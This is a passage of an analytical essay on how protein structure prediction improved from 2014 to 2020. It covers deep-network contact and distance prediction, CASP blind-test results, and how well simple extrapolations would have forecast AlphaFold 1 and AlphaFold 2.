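| 5djeB | 140 | 330 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| 5f5pH | 217 | 65 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| 5flgB | 260 | 113 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
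| 5f0pA | 462 | 212 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The scores are a little less impressive than they look. For 2nc8A, the model the server actually submitted scored 0.57, and on 5dcjA another server did just as well. The group also chose which cases to describe. Even so, no other server got close on four of the six, and the alignments were very shallow by earlier standards. The 2013 rule of thumb of five sequences per residue would have required more than 1,000 sequences for 5f5pH, which had 65.

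The same protein is the best evidence that the network wasn't copying known structures. The archive already held a fruit fly relative of this human protein, with 35 percent of the residues identical, but the two fold differently. According to Wang and colleagues, the other servers used the fly protein as a template and got the structure wrong.

At the end of 2016, a forecaster could have read the preprint and looked up CAMEO's scores, but the paper that collected these cases came out a few days later.

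### Other groups, smaller networks

In December 2016, Golkov, Skwark and colleagues presented *Protein contact prediction from amino acid co-evolution using convolutional networks* at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Their network was much smaller than the one from Xu's group, with only three layers and a window of 15 by 15 pairs. But for each pair of positions it received all 441 values of the 21 by 21 coupling table instead of a single score, so it could learn, for example, that a link between two water-repelling amino acids means something different from a link between two charged ones.

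They trained on 231 proteins from the CASP rounds of 2010 and 2012 and tested on 89 from CASP11. Precision over the top L long-range pairs was 43 percent, compared with 34 percent for MetaPSICOV and 28.5 percent for the coupling program that supplied the inputs. MetaPSICOV scored almost the same in this test as on Wang and colleagues' CASP11 proteins, so the two studies can be roughly compared. With three layers and 231 training proteins, they got a little under half of the gain that Xu's group got with more than 60 layers and 6,767 proteins. MetaPSICOV still did slightly better on the shallowest alignments, where its extra inputs helped.

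In the reviews that NIPS published, one referee complained that the network had learned from a few hundred proteins when the archive held over 100,000 structures. Another thought the paper belonged in a biology venue because, as machine learning, it was mostly "standard, off-the-shelf methodology". A forecaster could have taken both criticisms as signs of room for improvement. If standard tools and a small training set could beat the best method of 2014, a group with strong machine learning skills could probably do much better, even if it was new to proteins.

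A third network, DeepContact, had nine layers. Liu, Palmedo and colleagues (2018) reported in *Enhancing Evolutionary Couplings with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that its precision over the top L/2 pairs was 19 to 25 percentage points higher than CCMpred's, depending on the test set. It beat CCMpred even when CCMpred's scores were its only input. In the contact category of CASP12, it was roughly level with RaptorX-Contact, which was still unfinished. This leaves some doubt about how much RaptorX-Contact's greater depth mattered, although in Wang and colleagues' comparison, a nine-layer version of their network was about 10 percentage points less precise than the full one over the top L/10 pairs.

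Liu and colleagues wrote that the field was "near a paradigm shift" in modeling without templates. They used DeepContact's predictions and a standard folding program to build structures for 36 free-modeling targets from CASP12, but only four reached a TM-score of 0.5. None of the models built from CCMpred contacts scored above 0.3. When the paper came out in December 2017, readers could see that contact prediction had become much better, but that better contacts alone would not fold most hard targets.

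### From contacts to distances

One way to improve on contact prediction was to predict distances. A contact map treats a pair of residues 9 ångströms apart the same as a pair 40 ångströms apart, although the first pair is nearly in contact. Liu and colleagues noticed that DeepContact's output looked like a distance map even though they had trained it only on contacts, and that many of its false contacts lay just beyond the 8-ångström limit. The couplings evidently contained information about distance. Wang and colleagues had already pointed out in January 2017 that their network could predict a distance distribution for each pair, and that this should be more useful than contacts for building structures.

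Xu's *Distance-based Protein Folding Powered by Deep Learning*, posted in November 2018, a few weeks before the CASP13 results, used almost the same network but replaced the two answers, contact and no contact, with 25 distance ranges. Most of them are half an ångström wide, and the last covers everything beyond 16 ångströms. Adding up the probabilities of the ranges below 8 ångströms gives a contact prediction, which was slightly better than that of a network trained only on contacts. *Deducing high-accuracy protein contact-maps from a triplet of coevolutionary matrices*, a 2021 paper from another group, also found that training on distances improves contact prediction.

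Distances also constrain each other in a way that contacts don't. If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 6 from C, then A and C can be at most 11 apart. Xu's program selects 7L pairs that are probably within 15 ångströms and sets limits for each pair at one standard deviation below and above the mean of its distribution. It then passes the limits to the same kind of structure-building software that EVfold used, makes 200 models, and keeps the five that violate the limits least. It does this for several types of atoms and adds predicted backbone angles, but it needs no long folding simulation.

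Xu tested the program on 37 hard targets from CASP12, with a median of 58 effective sequences. The first column of numbers is the mean TM-score of each method's top-ranked model, and the second is the number of targets for which at least one of five models had the right fold.

| Method | Mean TM-score | Correct folds out of 37 |
|---|---|---|
| CCMpred contacts | 0.22 | 0 |
| MetaPSICOV contacts | 0.26 | 2 |
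| Xu's contacts | 0.35 | 10 |
| Best groups in CASP12 | 0.39 | 11 |
| Xu's distances | 0.47 | 21 |

Xu's text reports nine correct folds for his contacts, but his table lists ten. The best CASP12 groups had combined predicted contacts with fragments of known structures, long simulations and models from other servers. Xu beat them with a program that finished all 37 targets in four hours on one 20-processor computer, not counting input preparation.

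The comparison was fair in one important respect, because Xu used only sequences and training structures from before CASP12 began. But he ran it two years later, when the target structures were public, so he could adjust his method to them and the CASP12 groups could not. He also made changes besides predicting distances, but the backbone angles added less than 0.01 to the TM-score and the extra atom types added only a little, so distances probably explain most of the gain. On 41 hard CAMEO targets, which had more related sequences, the number of correct folds rose only from 23 to 30.

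The first blind results from CASP13 were promising but few. By 1 November 2018, structures were public for 15 of about 90 targets. Xu's servers found the right fold for two of the three he considered hardest. Those two proteins had 353 and 249 residues, and each had fewer than 150 effective sequences. No other automatic server found the right fold for any of the three, but the comparison excluded groups that did not enter as servers.

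Xu cites attempts at distance prediction from 1995 onwards, including one from 2014 whose distances were too inaccurate to give good models. Distance prediction succeeded once it used a deep network, and by 2018 at least two groups were taking this approach, since AlphaFold 1 also predicted distances. A careful reader could have expected this step from the start of 2017, when Wang and colleagues described it in print, but the size of its effect became public only weeks before the CASP13 results.

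### Did the networks recognise proteins they had seen?

A network with dozens of layers can store much of its training data. If a test protein resembles a training protein, a good prediction may simply reproduce a stored contact map, and the gain would then vanish on new folds. Removing similar sequences helps, but two proteins can share a fold even when far less than 25 percent of their residues match.

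To guard against copying, Wang and colleagues excluded training proteins that a standard sequence search linked, even weakly, to any test protein. They also tried modeling the test proteins with the training proteins as templates, to see how well copying would work. For the 398 membrane proteins, templates produced models with a TM-score above 0.5 in only 10 cases, while the network's contacts did so in 208. The network did nearly as well on membrane proteins when its training set contained none, so it must have learned patterns that hold across very different proteins.

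The defence is weaker for the CASP11 set, where the templates gave a correct fold for 44 of the 105 proteins, so many of them had usable relatives in the training set. The set also contains many easy targets. MetaPSICOV's precision over the top L/5 pairs was 54 percent on these 105 proteins, twice the 27 percent that Kosciolek and Jones reported for the hard CASP11 domains. A forecaster who used the figures for the 105 proteins as a guide to free modeling would have been too optimistic.

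Several checks suggest that overlap between training and test proteins explains only a small part of the improvement. Wang and colleagues estimated that a looser filter, or none, would raise precision by just 1 to 3 percent. Jones and colleagues removed from their benchmark every protein that shared a structural superfamily with the training set, which left 101 of 150, and MetaPSICOV's precision did not change significantly. Golkov and colleagues trained only on proteins from CASP rounds earlier than the one they tested on. The new folds in CAMEO are stronger evidence still, because nobody knew those structures when the server made its predictions.

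The agreement between groups is also good evidence, though the groups were not fully independent. Jian Peng, who led the work on DeepContact, had previously published with Xu, and all the networks started from much the same couplings. But the networks differed in depth, inputs and training data, and each beat the best methods of 2014.

None of these papers found a limit to improvement, but there were signs of diminishing returns. In Wang and colleagues' tests, going from 9 to 30 layers added about 7 percentage points of precision over the top L/10 pairs, and doubling to 60 added only 3 more. Xu found that 25 distance ranges worked better than 12, but 52 brought no clear further gain. On the 37 hard CASP12 targets, his predicted distances were still wrong by about 4 ångströms on average. Even at the end of 2018, a forecaster had good reason to expect many more correct folds by 2020, but these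 results showed no clear way to reduce errors to 1.5 ångströms.

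## What the blind tests of 2014 and 2016 showed

Most of the scores in the last two sections come from proteins whose structures the researchers could look up. The CASP rounds of 2014 and 2016 tested the same kinds of methods blind, on free-modeling targets. A forecaster would have drawn a trend from these rounds.

### A low average and one very good model

For years, the best average contact precision on free-modeling targets had stayed at 20 percent or a little above. In 2014 it rose to 27 percent, with a server that ran MetaPSICOV. Kosciolek and Jones list that server's results for all 40 domains, and they vary widely. Precision was above 50 percent for only five domains, and it averaged 15 percent for the 11 domains with fewer than ten effective sequences.

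The average moved so little mainly because the alignments were shallow. MetaPSICOV worked well with about 200 or more effective sequences, but 28 of the 40 domains had fewer. This is partly due to how CASP sorts its targets. Most large families already have a template, so many of the free-modeling targets come from small ones.

The 12 domains with deeper alignments also did worse than expected. On proteins of known structure, MetaPSICOV's precision levelled off at about 80 percent from roughly 300 effective sequences, but on these 12 domains it averaged 34 percent. This was partly because the server searched for relatives of the whole chain at once. If a hard domain sat next to an easy one, relatives of the easy domain filled the alignment. One domain appeared to have 302 effective sequences, but Kosciolek and Jones found only 12 when they searched with that domain alone. For a membrane domain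 in target T0826, the number of effective sequences hardly changed, but aligning them properly raised precision from 7.5 to 62.5 percent. Some of the later improvement therefore required more careful alignments rather than new theory.

Target T0806, a protein of 256 residues, showed how accurate predictions could be with a deep alignment. It had 561 effective sequences, more than any other domain in the set, and MetaPSICOV's precision on it was 84 percent. David Baker's group used contacts from its own program, GREMLIN, to guide Rosetta, and the resulting model had an error of 3.6 ångströms over the whole chain and 2.9 over 223 residues. The group's model of T0824, a protein of 108 residues, had an error of 4.2 ångströms, or 2.7 over 77 residues. The group's paper, *Large-scale determination of previously unsolved protein structures using evolutionary information*, describes these models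 as considerably more accurate than any earlier CASP prediction for a protein of more than 100 residues without a relative of known structure.

This result required both the contacts and a better way of searching for the structure. Without contacts, Rosetta's calculations did not converge on an answer. The group's automatic server, which lacked a new step for recombining and refining the best candidate models, was off by 11.6 ångströms on T0806. Running the calculation for longer after the deadline also reduced the error, to 2.1 ångströms over 245 residues, but the structure was public by then.

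Other successes were less spectacular. Jones's group modeled T0836, a membrane protein with five helices, using only 50 effective sequences and a set of predicted contacts that was 44 percent correct. The model had a TM-score of 0.60, so the fold was right. In all, the group reached a GDT_TS above 40 on eight free-modeling targets.

Another part of the 2014 round tested how much extra information about a target helped predictors. Kinch, Li and colleagues, in *Assessment of CASP11 contact-assisted predictions*, found that predicted contacts helped relatively little overall, but correct contacts significantly improved the average model for most targets. This suggested that the folding programs could use good contacts and were limited mostly by the lack of them. A forecaster at the end of 2014 could reasonably have expected predicted structures to improve once contact predictions became more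 precise.

Kosciolek and Jones were cautious about when that would be. They thought contact prediction could not solve structure prediction on its own without many more sequences or a better way of using the few available. They also doubted that more sequencing would be enough, because some proteins may have very few relatives anywhere in nature. They argued that for the smallest alignments, no algorithm could extract a coevolution signal that the sequences did not contain.

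### Contact precision in 2016

Schaarschmidt and colleagues assessed the 2016 predictions, which came from 34 groups and covered 38 free-modeling domains. The best group's average precision was 47 percent, and 12 groups were above 40 percent. The 2014 winner had been well ahead of the other groups with 27 percent, and 26 groups did better than that in 2016.

When the assessors included medium-range contacts, precision over the top L/5 pairs passed 90 percent for almost half the targets and reached 100 percent for six. (The abstract of their paper has "more than half", but the main text and chart caption have "almost half".) These figures use the best predictions for each target, so no single method did this well on all the targets.

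RaptorX-Contact, which was still unfinished, ranked first for precision over the top L/5 and top L/2 pairs. MetaPSICOV2, the new version from Jones's group, came second, with an average precision of 43.27 percent on the 35 free-modeling domains that its developers analysed. Schaarschmidt and colleagues found no significant difference among the ten or so best groups, so the order at the top meant little.

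### Better methods or easier targets?

Schaarschmidt and colleagues attribute the rise to the combination of coevolution with machine learning and to the growth of sequence databases. In support, they show that a target's average precision rose with alignment depth (R² of about 0.56 on a logarithmic scale) but was almost unrelated to its length (R² of 0.03). These correlations show which targets were easier within one round, but they don't explain why the average rose between rounds, because each round used different proteins.

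Running an old program on the new targets is a better test of how much the programs themselves improved. In *Improved protein contact predictions with the MetaPSICOV2 server in CASP12*, Daniel Buchan and David Jones ran the 2014 version of their program on the 2016 targets that the new server had handled as whole chains. The old version scored 43.6 percent and the new one 45.5 percent. The old version had scored only 27 percent in the 2014 round, so most of the apparent progress came without any change to the program. The 2016 set probably included some borderline targets that were easier than true free-modeling ones, but the small gap between the two versions fits the group's own benchmark, where precision over the top L pairs rose only from 51 to 53 percent.

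The alignments explain part of the difference. The table compares the Jones group's results in the two rounds.

| | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Free-modeling domains analysed | 40 | 35 |
| Mean precision, top L/5 long-range pairs | 27% | 43% |
| Median effective sequences | 44 | 42 |
| Domains with more than 500 effective sequences | 1 | 6 |
| Mean precision without those domains | 25% | 35% |

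The median target had no more relatives in 2016 than in 2014, but more targets had very many, which raised the mean. A few targets may have been easy for other reasons. MetaPSICOV2 was 95 percent right on T0900 with only seven effective sequences, but T0900 resembles a common type of fold that was in the network's training set. Buchan and Jones suspected that it wasn't really a free-modeling target.

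They concluded that CASP had probably overstated the improvement in their method, and in everyone else's, by a considerable margin. By their estimate, the changes to their server added no more than about 5 points, while the choice of targets and the larger databases added about 13. (These add up to slightly more than the 16 points by which their score rose.)

If 13 points is about right, the best program of 2014 would have scored around 40 percent on the 2016 targets. Better methods would then account for about 7 points of RaptorX-Contact's 47 percent, or roughly a third of the 20-point gain since 2014. Of the 26 groups that passed the 2014 winner's score, only the 12 above 40 percent would have beaten the older program on the same targets.

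Results on the 2014 targets support this view. *EPSILON-CP*, a paper on a deep learning method that combined several sources of information, reports a precision of 30.5 percent on 26 of the 2014 domains, compared with 28.4 percent for MetaPSICOV. At least on those proteins, using a newer method with a deep network was not enough to bring precision near 47 percent.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues found almost no change in average difficulty across the rounds, but they measured difficulty by how closely a target resembles proteins of known structure. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in the organisers' overview of the 2016 round, *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)—Round XII*, that this scale ignores how many related sequences a target has. The 2016 targets could therefore have been about as far from any template as those of 2014 while more of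 them had very deep alignments.

There was also a bias in the other direction. *Evaluation of template-based modeling in CASP13* notes that targets had been substantially larger since 2014. Assessors are also less likely to split a protein into separate domains if some group has placed its parts correctly relative to each other. As methods improve, the units they have to predict may therefore become larger and more complex, which hides some of the progress.

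A forecast depends heavily on whether the 13 points came from larger databases, which would keep growing, or from a lucky draw of targets, which could not be counted on to recur in 2018. UniRef100, one standard collection, had grown by 67 percent between March 2013 and May 2014, from 21.8 to 36.5 million entries. Buchan and Jones did not separate the two effects, so their estimate shows that 20 points per round was too steep a trend but not what the right one was. Their warning came only in September 2017, when the paper appeared. At the end of 2016, most people would have taken the rise from 27 to 47 percent at face value.

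### Which algorithms deserved the credit

Part of the gain did come from better methods, but there was some disagreement about which ones. Schaarschmidt and colleagues cite predictors who saw deeper networks as one of the main causes. Looking back in 2019, Kryshtafovych and colleagues gave most of the credit to properly separating direct from indirect correlations, together with largely conventional machine learning. They thought deep networks were only being tried out in 2016 and needed more time to show a clear effect.

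The rankings give each side some support. MetaPSICOV2 came second with a first-stage network of only two hidden layers. The Baker group's GREMLIN entry, which separated direct from indirect correlations but did not feed the results into a trained network, ranked 22nd of 32 methods for precision over the top L/5 pairs. By 2016, good coupling analysis was evidently not enough to compete, although the network on top of it could still be simple.

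I would not settle this from one round's rankings, but the answer affects the forecast.

If deep networks had contributed little by 2016, most of their effect was still to come. The preprint that Xu's group had already released gave good reason to expect this, because the finished RaptorX-Contact far outperformed MetaPSICOV in the group's own tests.

### How far the structures improved

In 2012, no group submitted a model with a GDT_TS above 50 for any free-modeling target longer than 100 residues. Groups passed that score on four such targets in 2014 and on half of the 32 in 2016. Moult and colleagues attribute the change mainly to better contact predictions, since models were about twice as accurate when contact precision was highest as when it was lowest. Progress was smaller on shorter proteins because older methods that assemble fragments of known structures already handled many of them.

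These counts use the best model from any group, so no single method had folded half of the large targets. For T0866, part of an *E. coli* protein, the best model had a GDT_TS of 80, while 20 server models averaged 39. This target had the deepest alignment of the round, with 5,095 sequences, and the best contact predictions for it were 100 percent correct over the top L/5 pairs. The successful group also used its contacts to find similar known structures that a sequence search had missed, so it did not build the model from contacts alone.

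In *Assessment of hard target modeling in CASP12*, Abriata, Tamò and colleagues (2018) ranked the models for hard targets by GDT_TS and five other measures. The paper's full title describes the role of contact prediction as "emerging", which is more restrained than the "dramatic improvements" in the organisers' overview.

Schaarschmidt and colleagues tested directly how much the new contacts helped. They took 14 single-domain targets and gave Rosetta the contacts from each of the 32 methods, in lists of six different lengths. They built 1,000 models for each combination, more than 2.6 million in total, and compared them with models that Rosetta had built without contacts.

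Contacts helped on most targets. For T0915, they raised the best model's GDT_TS from 35 to 52, enough to turn a wrong fold into a right one. Contacts also made it easier to recognise a good model. Without them, Rosetta's best model on any target scored 63, but the best among the five models it ranked highest for each target scored 45. With contacts, both scores were 70.

But the results for seven of the 14 targets were so poor that the assessors left them out of the more detailed comparisons. For the other seven, more precise contact lists did not always produce better structures. For T0866, some lists that were nearly 100 percent correct brought little or no improvement. Contacts from iFold_1 and Deepfold-Contact, which ranked among the best methods for contact prediction, made the models worse in most of the cases tested. One reason may be that even the best top L/5 lists contained only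 3 to 15 percent of a target's contacts. The test probably understates how useful the contacts were, because it used a short, coarse version of Rosetta's procedure and penalised models for violating any predicted contact, even a false one.

### Why the two trends looked so different

Contact precision stayed at about 20 percent for a long time, then rose to 27 percent and then to 47 percent. But the main CASP chart showed little sign of a breakthrough. It plots the backbone accuracy of the best models against target difficulty, with one trend line for each round. Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most recent rounds before 2018 had shown "very limited overall improvement" on this measure.

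Yet the same organisers had described the 2016 results for free modeling as a dramatic improvement. Part of the explanation is that the chart covers every kind of target, and templates had long determined the accuracy of the easier ones. For template-based targets, the lines for 2002 and 2014 were only modestly apart. Accuracy on these targets rose substantially in 2016, but the organisers found no sign that contact prediction had directly contributed. They pointed to better alignments with the template and better modeling of the parts the template did not cover.

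The choice of statistic also matters, because the share of large targets above a GDT_TS of 50 can rise quickly when many models are just below that mark, even if the average improves only a little. The organisers made their later judgment after seeing the 2018 results, which made all the earlier gains look small.

*AlphaFold developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper share the 2023 Albert Lasker Basic Medical Research Award*, a retrospective article, takes a middle position, describing results as having largely levelled off by 2014, after correction for the larger databases, with a noticeable gain in 2016. That is probably the fairest reading of the backbone scores. They gave almost no warning of AlphaFold at the end of 2014 and some by the end of 2016, mainly to readers who looked at the hard targets separately.

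Contact precision was the earlier signal of progress because structure prediction depended on it, but it also exaggerated the pace. Changes in targets and databases may have accounted for two thirds of the 2016 jump in precision, and the assessors' Rosetta test showed that much of the remaining gain could fail to improve the predicted structures. A careful forecaster would have needed to track both contact precision and structure accuracy, as well as alignment depths.

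### What the researchers expected next

In their overview of the 2016 round, Moult and colleagues called contact prediction the clearest case in CASP's history of a theoretical advance leading to better models. They expected the methods to become more useful as genome sequencing deepened the alignments. Buchan and Jones also expected gains from larger databases and more sensitive searches. They thought networks could also be trained better on shallow alignments, because MetaPSICOV2 had already passed 50 percent precision on five targets with fewer than 100 effective sequences.

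That last expectation mattered because most hard targets had shallow alignments. Schaarschmidt and colleagues had found something similar across the field. Earlier work had suggested that predictions needed a minimum of 0.3 to 1 effective sequences per residue, but in 2016 some were more than 50 percent correct with only about 0.1. For a protein of 150 residues, that is about 15 sequences instead of 45 to 150.

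Neither the organisers nor Buchan and Jones gave a score or a date for the progress they expected. The organisers still considered template-based models the most accurate, and noted that models rarely matched structures from X-ray crystallography. Many people had hoped physics would bring models to that level. The 2016 results did not clearly contradict this hope, since three of the four best refinement methods used molecular dynamics, which simulates the forces between atoms. But these methods sometimes made a model worse, and the organisers found it hard to recommend them for routine use.

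## Extrapolating the CASP scores to 2018 and 2020

Anyone at the time could have roughly forecast the 2018 and 2020 CASP scores from those already published. The extrapolations below are new calculations from those earlier scores, not forecasts that anyone recorded at the time. They show what a reader would have expected by assuming only that recent progress would continue.

### Contact precision in 2018

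The best group's contact precision on free-modeling targets was 27 percent in 2014 and 47 percent in 2016. A straight line through these scores rises 20 points a round, which gives 67 percent for 2018 and 87 percent for 2020. It would pass 100 percent in 2022, so a curve that levels off makes more sense. A straight line in log-odds is one such curve. It assumes that the odds, the ratio of correct pairs to incorrect ones, grow by the same factor each round. They rose from 27/73, or 0.37, in 2014 to 47/53, or 0.89, in 2016, a factor of 2.4. Growth by the same factor gives odds of 2.13 for 2018, which is a precision of 68 percent, and 5.1 for 2020, which is 84 percent.

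Both forecasts for 2018 were very close. *Assessing the accuracy of contact predictions in CASP13* (Shrestha, Fajardo and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best precision was just over 70 percent. The winning score from 2016 would have ranked below the top third of groups in 2018.

The forecasts were closer than could reasonably be expected, given how much precision varies between targets. If its standard deviation is about 30 points, which is plausible because one program's scores in 2016 ran from 4 to 100 percent, the average over about 40 targets has a standard error of nearly 5 points. Extending a line through two such averages increases the error to about 11 points in 2018 and 17 in 2020. The forecast for 2018 should therefore have been a range of roughly 56 to 78 percent, with about a one in three chance that the result would fall outside it.

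The slope was also doubtful. If Buchan and Jones were right about the targets and databases, better methods accounted for only about 7 of the 20 points gained between 2014 and 2016. If only that part had continued, precision would have reached 54 percent in 2018. Databases kept growing, so a fair forecast was between 54 and 67 percent. Precision rose above that range because methods improved faster after 2016, when many groups adopted deep residual networks. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found higher precision in 2018 than in 2016 over a wide range of alignment depths, so an easier set of targets can't explain the whole gain. The straight-line forecast was accurate partly because it overestimated how fast methods had been improving by about as much as their improvement then sped up.

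A forecaster at the end of 2014 would have done much worse. Precision had risen from about 20 percent to 27, so linear extrapolation gives 41 percent for 2018, and constant growth in the odds gives 45. Adding the 2016 data changes the forecast by more than 20 points.

### Did contact prediction stall in 2020?

Each forecast in the table uses only the last two scores available at its date.

| Last score used | Method | Forecast for 2018 | Forecast for 2020 |
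|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Straight line | 41% | 48% |
| 2014 | Constant growth in odds | 45% | 54% |
| 2016 | Straight line | 67% | 87% |
| 2016 | Constant growth in odds | 68% | 84% |
| 2018 | Straight line | – | 93% |
| 2018 | Constant growth in odds | – | 86% |
| | **Best group's actual score** | 70% | 67% |

The 2020 score comes from the winning group, at the Chinese technology company Tencent. *When Homologous Sequences Meet Structural Decoys* (Shen, Wu and colleagues) reports it as 66.55 percent on 22 free-modeling domains. The extrapolations that had worked well for 2018 therefore overshot the 2020 score by 17 to 20 percentage points, and adding the 2018 score to the data made them less accurate.

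The official assessment found no progress either. *Assessing the accuracy of contact and distance predictions in CASP14* (Ruiz-Serra, Pontes and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 64 percent for the top five groups, compared with 65 percent in 2018. At the conference, two of the assessors, Lepore and Valencia (2020), had reported 70 percent for the top ten groups, but even that would be no improvement on the best score of 2018.

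The targets were harder in 2020, though. About 30 percent of the free-modeling targets had fewer than 0.2 effective sequences per residue, compared with about 10 percent in 2018. They also resembled known structures less than the targets of any earlier round, and they contained fewer strands, whose contacts with each other are the easiest to predict.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also report the best precision any group achieved on each target, separately for shallow and deep alignments. These figures are lower than the averages above, presumably because they cover a longer list of pairs.

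| Effective sequences per residue | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 29% | 38% |
| 0.2 or more | 52% | 61% |
| All free-modeling targets | 50% | 55% |

Precision rose by 9 points in both groups of targets but by only 5 overall, because the 2020 round had more shallow alignments. With the 2018 mix of targets, the 2020 average would have been 0.1 × 38 + 0.9 × 61, or about 59 percent. So contact prediction was still improving, but more slowly, and the gain of 9 points was less than half of what the straight line required. A wider comparison that adds 15 borderline targets shows a similar gain, with the top five groups averaging 74 percent, up from 64 in 2018.

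The winner, Tencent's group, could also have scored higher with more data. It had not used BFD, a very large collection of metagenomic sequences that several leading structure groups relied on. When Shen and colleagues added BFD after the round, precision over the top L long-range pairs rose from 42 to 51 percent. The structures were already public by then, so this isn't a blind result, but most of the gain came from sequences that had been available during the contest.

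The measure was also becoming less informative. In 2018 the best predictions for 10 of the 31 free-modeling targets were 100 percent correct over the top L/5 pairs, so scores on those targets could not improve. But much was still left to predict. Shrestha and colleagues put the F-score over the top L pairs, which also accounts for missed contacts, at only about 24 percent.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggested in 2021 that contact scores had stopped rising because most creative effort had gone into predicting distances. If so, a forecaster who used contact precision as an early sign of better structures was tracking a measure the leading groups no longer tried to maximise.

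### AlQuraishi's chart of structure scores

AlQuraishi, a Harvard biologist who competed in the 2018 round, charted structure scores in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, a blog post he wrote just after the conference. One curve shows the top group in each round, and another shows the runner-up. Each point is the group's mean GDT_TS on free-modeling targets, with a 95 percent confidence interval. A dashed line shows what the top group would have scored in 2018 if the top score had risen by the average gain per round from 2012 to 2016.

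AlphaFold 1 gained about 1.8 times as much as this line projected, or roughly "two CASPs in one", in AlQuraishi's words. The runner-up, a server from Yang Zhang's group at the University of Michigan, fell almost exactly on the line. AlQuraishi ranked the groups by the assessors' formula, so the top group did not always have the highest mean. In 2012, another group's mean was higher.

His text gives the ratio but not the scores. In *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, the blogger automatic-ally (2018) read the scores off the chart as 40 in 2016 and about 58 in 2018. If those 18 points were 1.8 times the usual gain, the usual gain was 10 points a round. At that pace, the best group would have scored 50 in 2018 and 60 in 2020. If AlphaFold 1's pace had continued after 2018, the best group would have reached 76 in 2020.

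These levels are approximate. If scores rose 10 points a round, the top group of 2012 would have scored 20, which is about what a random model scores. That seems too low for the best group in the world, so either the chart reading or the estimated pace is probably off by several points.

A bigger problem with the usual pace is that progress between 2012 and 2016 was very uneven. AlQuraishi describes the 2014 gain as barely visible and the 2016 gain as about equal to AlphaFold 1's. On the blogger's scale, that means roughly 2 points in 2014 and 18 in 2016. Extrapolating from the 2016 gain alone would have given a forecast of 40 + 18 = 58 for 2018, which was AlphaFold 1's score.

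So the claim that AlphaFold 1 beat the trend depends on including the nearly flat round of 2014 in the average. Leaving that round out was defensible, since coevolution methods were only just entering CASP. But deep alignments had inflated the gain in 2016. At the end of 2016, a forecaster could have justified predicting any score from 50 to 58 for 2018, and AlphaFold 1 scored at the top of that range.

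At the end of 2014, the curve gave almost no reason to expect such scores. It had been flat for about ten years before 2012, and gaining another 2 points in each of the next two rounds would have left the best group's score in the twenties in 2018.

A forecaster could also have predicted structure scores from contact scores. From 2012 to 2016, contact precision rose by about 27 points and the top group's GDT_TS by about 20, or three quarters of a point for each point of precision. The straight-line forecast of 67 percent precision for 2018 would then imply a GDT_TS of about 55, between the runner-up and AlphaFold 1. This agreement is weak support for the method, because the ratio comes from two rounds and the link between contacts and structures was loose. The same ratio would have implied no improvement in structures in 2020, when the best contact score fell slightly.

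Other measures confirm that predicted structures had improved across the field by 2018, not just DeepMind's. The organisers' trend line for the best models stayed above 60 even for the hardest targets, where the lines for earlier rounds had dropped steeply. Abriata, Tamo and Dal Peraro (2019), in *A further leap of improvement in tertiary structure prediction in CASP13*, found at least one model with roughly the right fold for every hard target, probably for the first time in CASP. For several targets of fewer than 150 residues, many groups submitted models with errors below 3 ångströms.

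### How far AlphaFold 2 exceeded the forecasts

On 30 November 2020, DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) announced a median GDT_TS of 92.4 over all targets and 87.0 on free-modeling targets. The 87.0 figure uses the best of five submitted models for each target. The forecasts came from a chart of means, and a few failures can lower a mean much more than a median.

The assessors' figures match the chart better. *Topology evaluation of models for difficult targets in the 14th round* (Kinch, Pei and colleagues, 2021) gives AlphaFold 2 a mean score of 84.6, counting only the model that AlphaFold 2 ranked first for each target. The 38 targets include 23 free-modeling and 15 borderline ones, so the set is somewhat easier than free modeling alone. AlphaFold 2 scored above 70 on 33 targets, above 80 on 29 and above 90 on 14.

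| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from 2016, usual pace of 10 points | 50 | 60 |
| Forecast from 2016, latest gain of 18 points repeated | 58 | 76 |
| Forecast from AlphaFold 1, usual pace | – | 68 |
| Forecast from AlphaFold 1, its own pace | – | 76 |
| **DeepMind's actual score** | about 58 | 84.6 (mean), 87.0 (median) |

Even the forecast that assumed the fastest progress was 9 points below AlphaFold 2's mean score and 11 below its median. The forecast that extended the usual pace from 2016 was about 25 points too low. At the usual 10 points per round, the improvement from AlphaFold 1 to AlphaFold 2 would have taken almost three rounds, but it took one.

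The mean probably understates how well AlphaFold 2 did. Two of the three lowest-scoring targets had structures from nuclear magnetic resonance. For one, T1029, the best models fitted the experimental data better than the published structure did. The other, T1027, is flexible, and the models may show one of the shapes it takes. The third target is part of a bacterial flagellum, in which 52 copies hold each other in shape, and the predictors had not received details of this assembly.

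Allowing for the upper limit of the scale does not improve the forecast. GDT_TS cannot exceed 100, so gains should become harder near the top. If the odds grow by the same factor as they did from 40 to 58, the forecast for 2020 drops from 76 to 74. If the scale runs only from 20 to the practical ceiling of 90, it drops to about 75. AlphaFold 2's gain was about twice AlphaFold 1's in log-odds on the full scale, and about one and a half times as large in points.

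The forecast is later with GDT_HA, a stricter score that halves the four distance cutoffs to 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. AlQuraishi charted it too, because many practical uses need this level of detail. The blogger read AlphaFold 1's gain on this score as 27 to 40, about twice the usual gain. Another 13 points would bring the score to only 53 in 2020. Reaching 90 would take almost three more rounds, or until 2026. On GDT_TS, at AlphaFold 1's pace, the score would reach 90 by 2022. The choice of score could therefore move a forecast of "solved" by four years, though 90 on GDT_HA is much harder to achieve.

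AlphaFold 2 must also have beaten the GDT_HA forecast. GDT_TS averages the shares of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms, and GDT_HA uses a cutoff of 0.5 ångströms instead of 8. The shares at those two cutoffs can differ by at most 100 points, and each makes up a quarter of its score, so the scores can differ by at most 25 points. AlphaFold 2's mean GDT_TS was 84.6, so its mean GDT_HA on the same targets was at least 59.6, and probably well above that.

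Contact precision did not predict this jump. T1064, a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, had only 0.11 effective sequences per residue. No group in the contact category got more than 13 percent of its top L/5 long-range pairs right. AlphaFold 2 scored 87.0 on the same protein, with an error of 1.4 ångströms over almost the whole structure, while the next best model scored 42.9.

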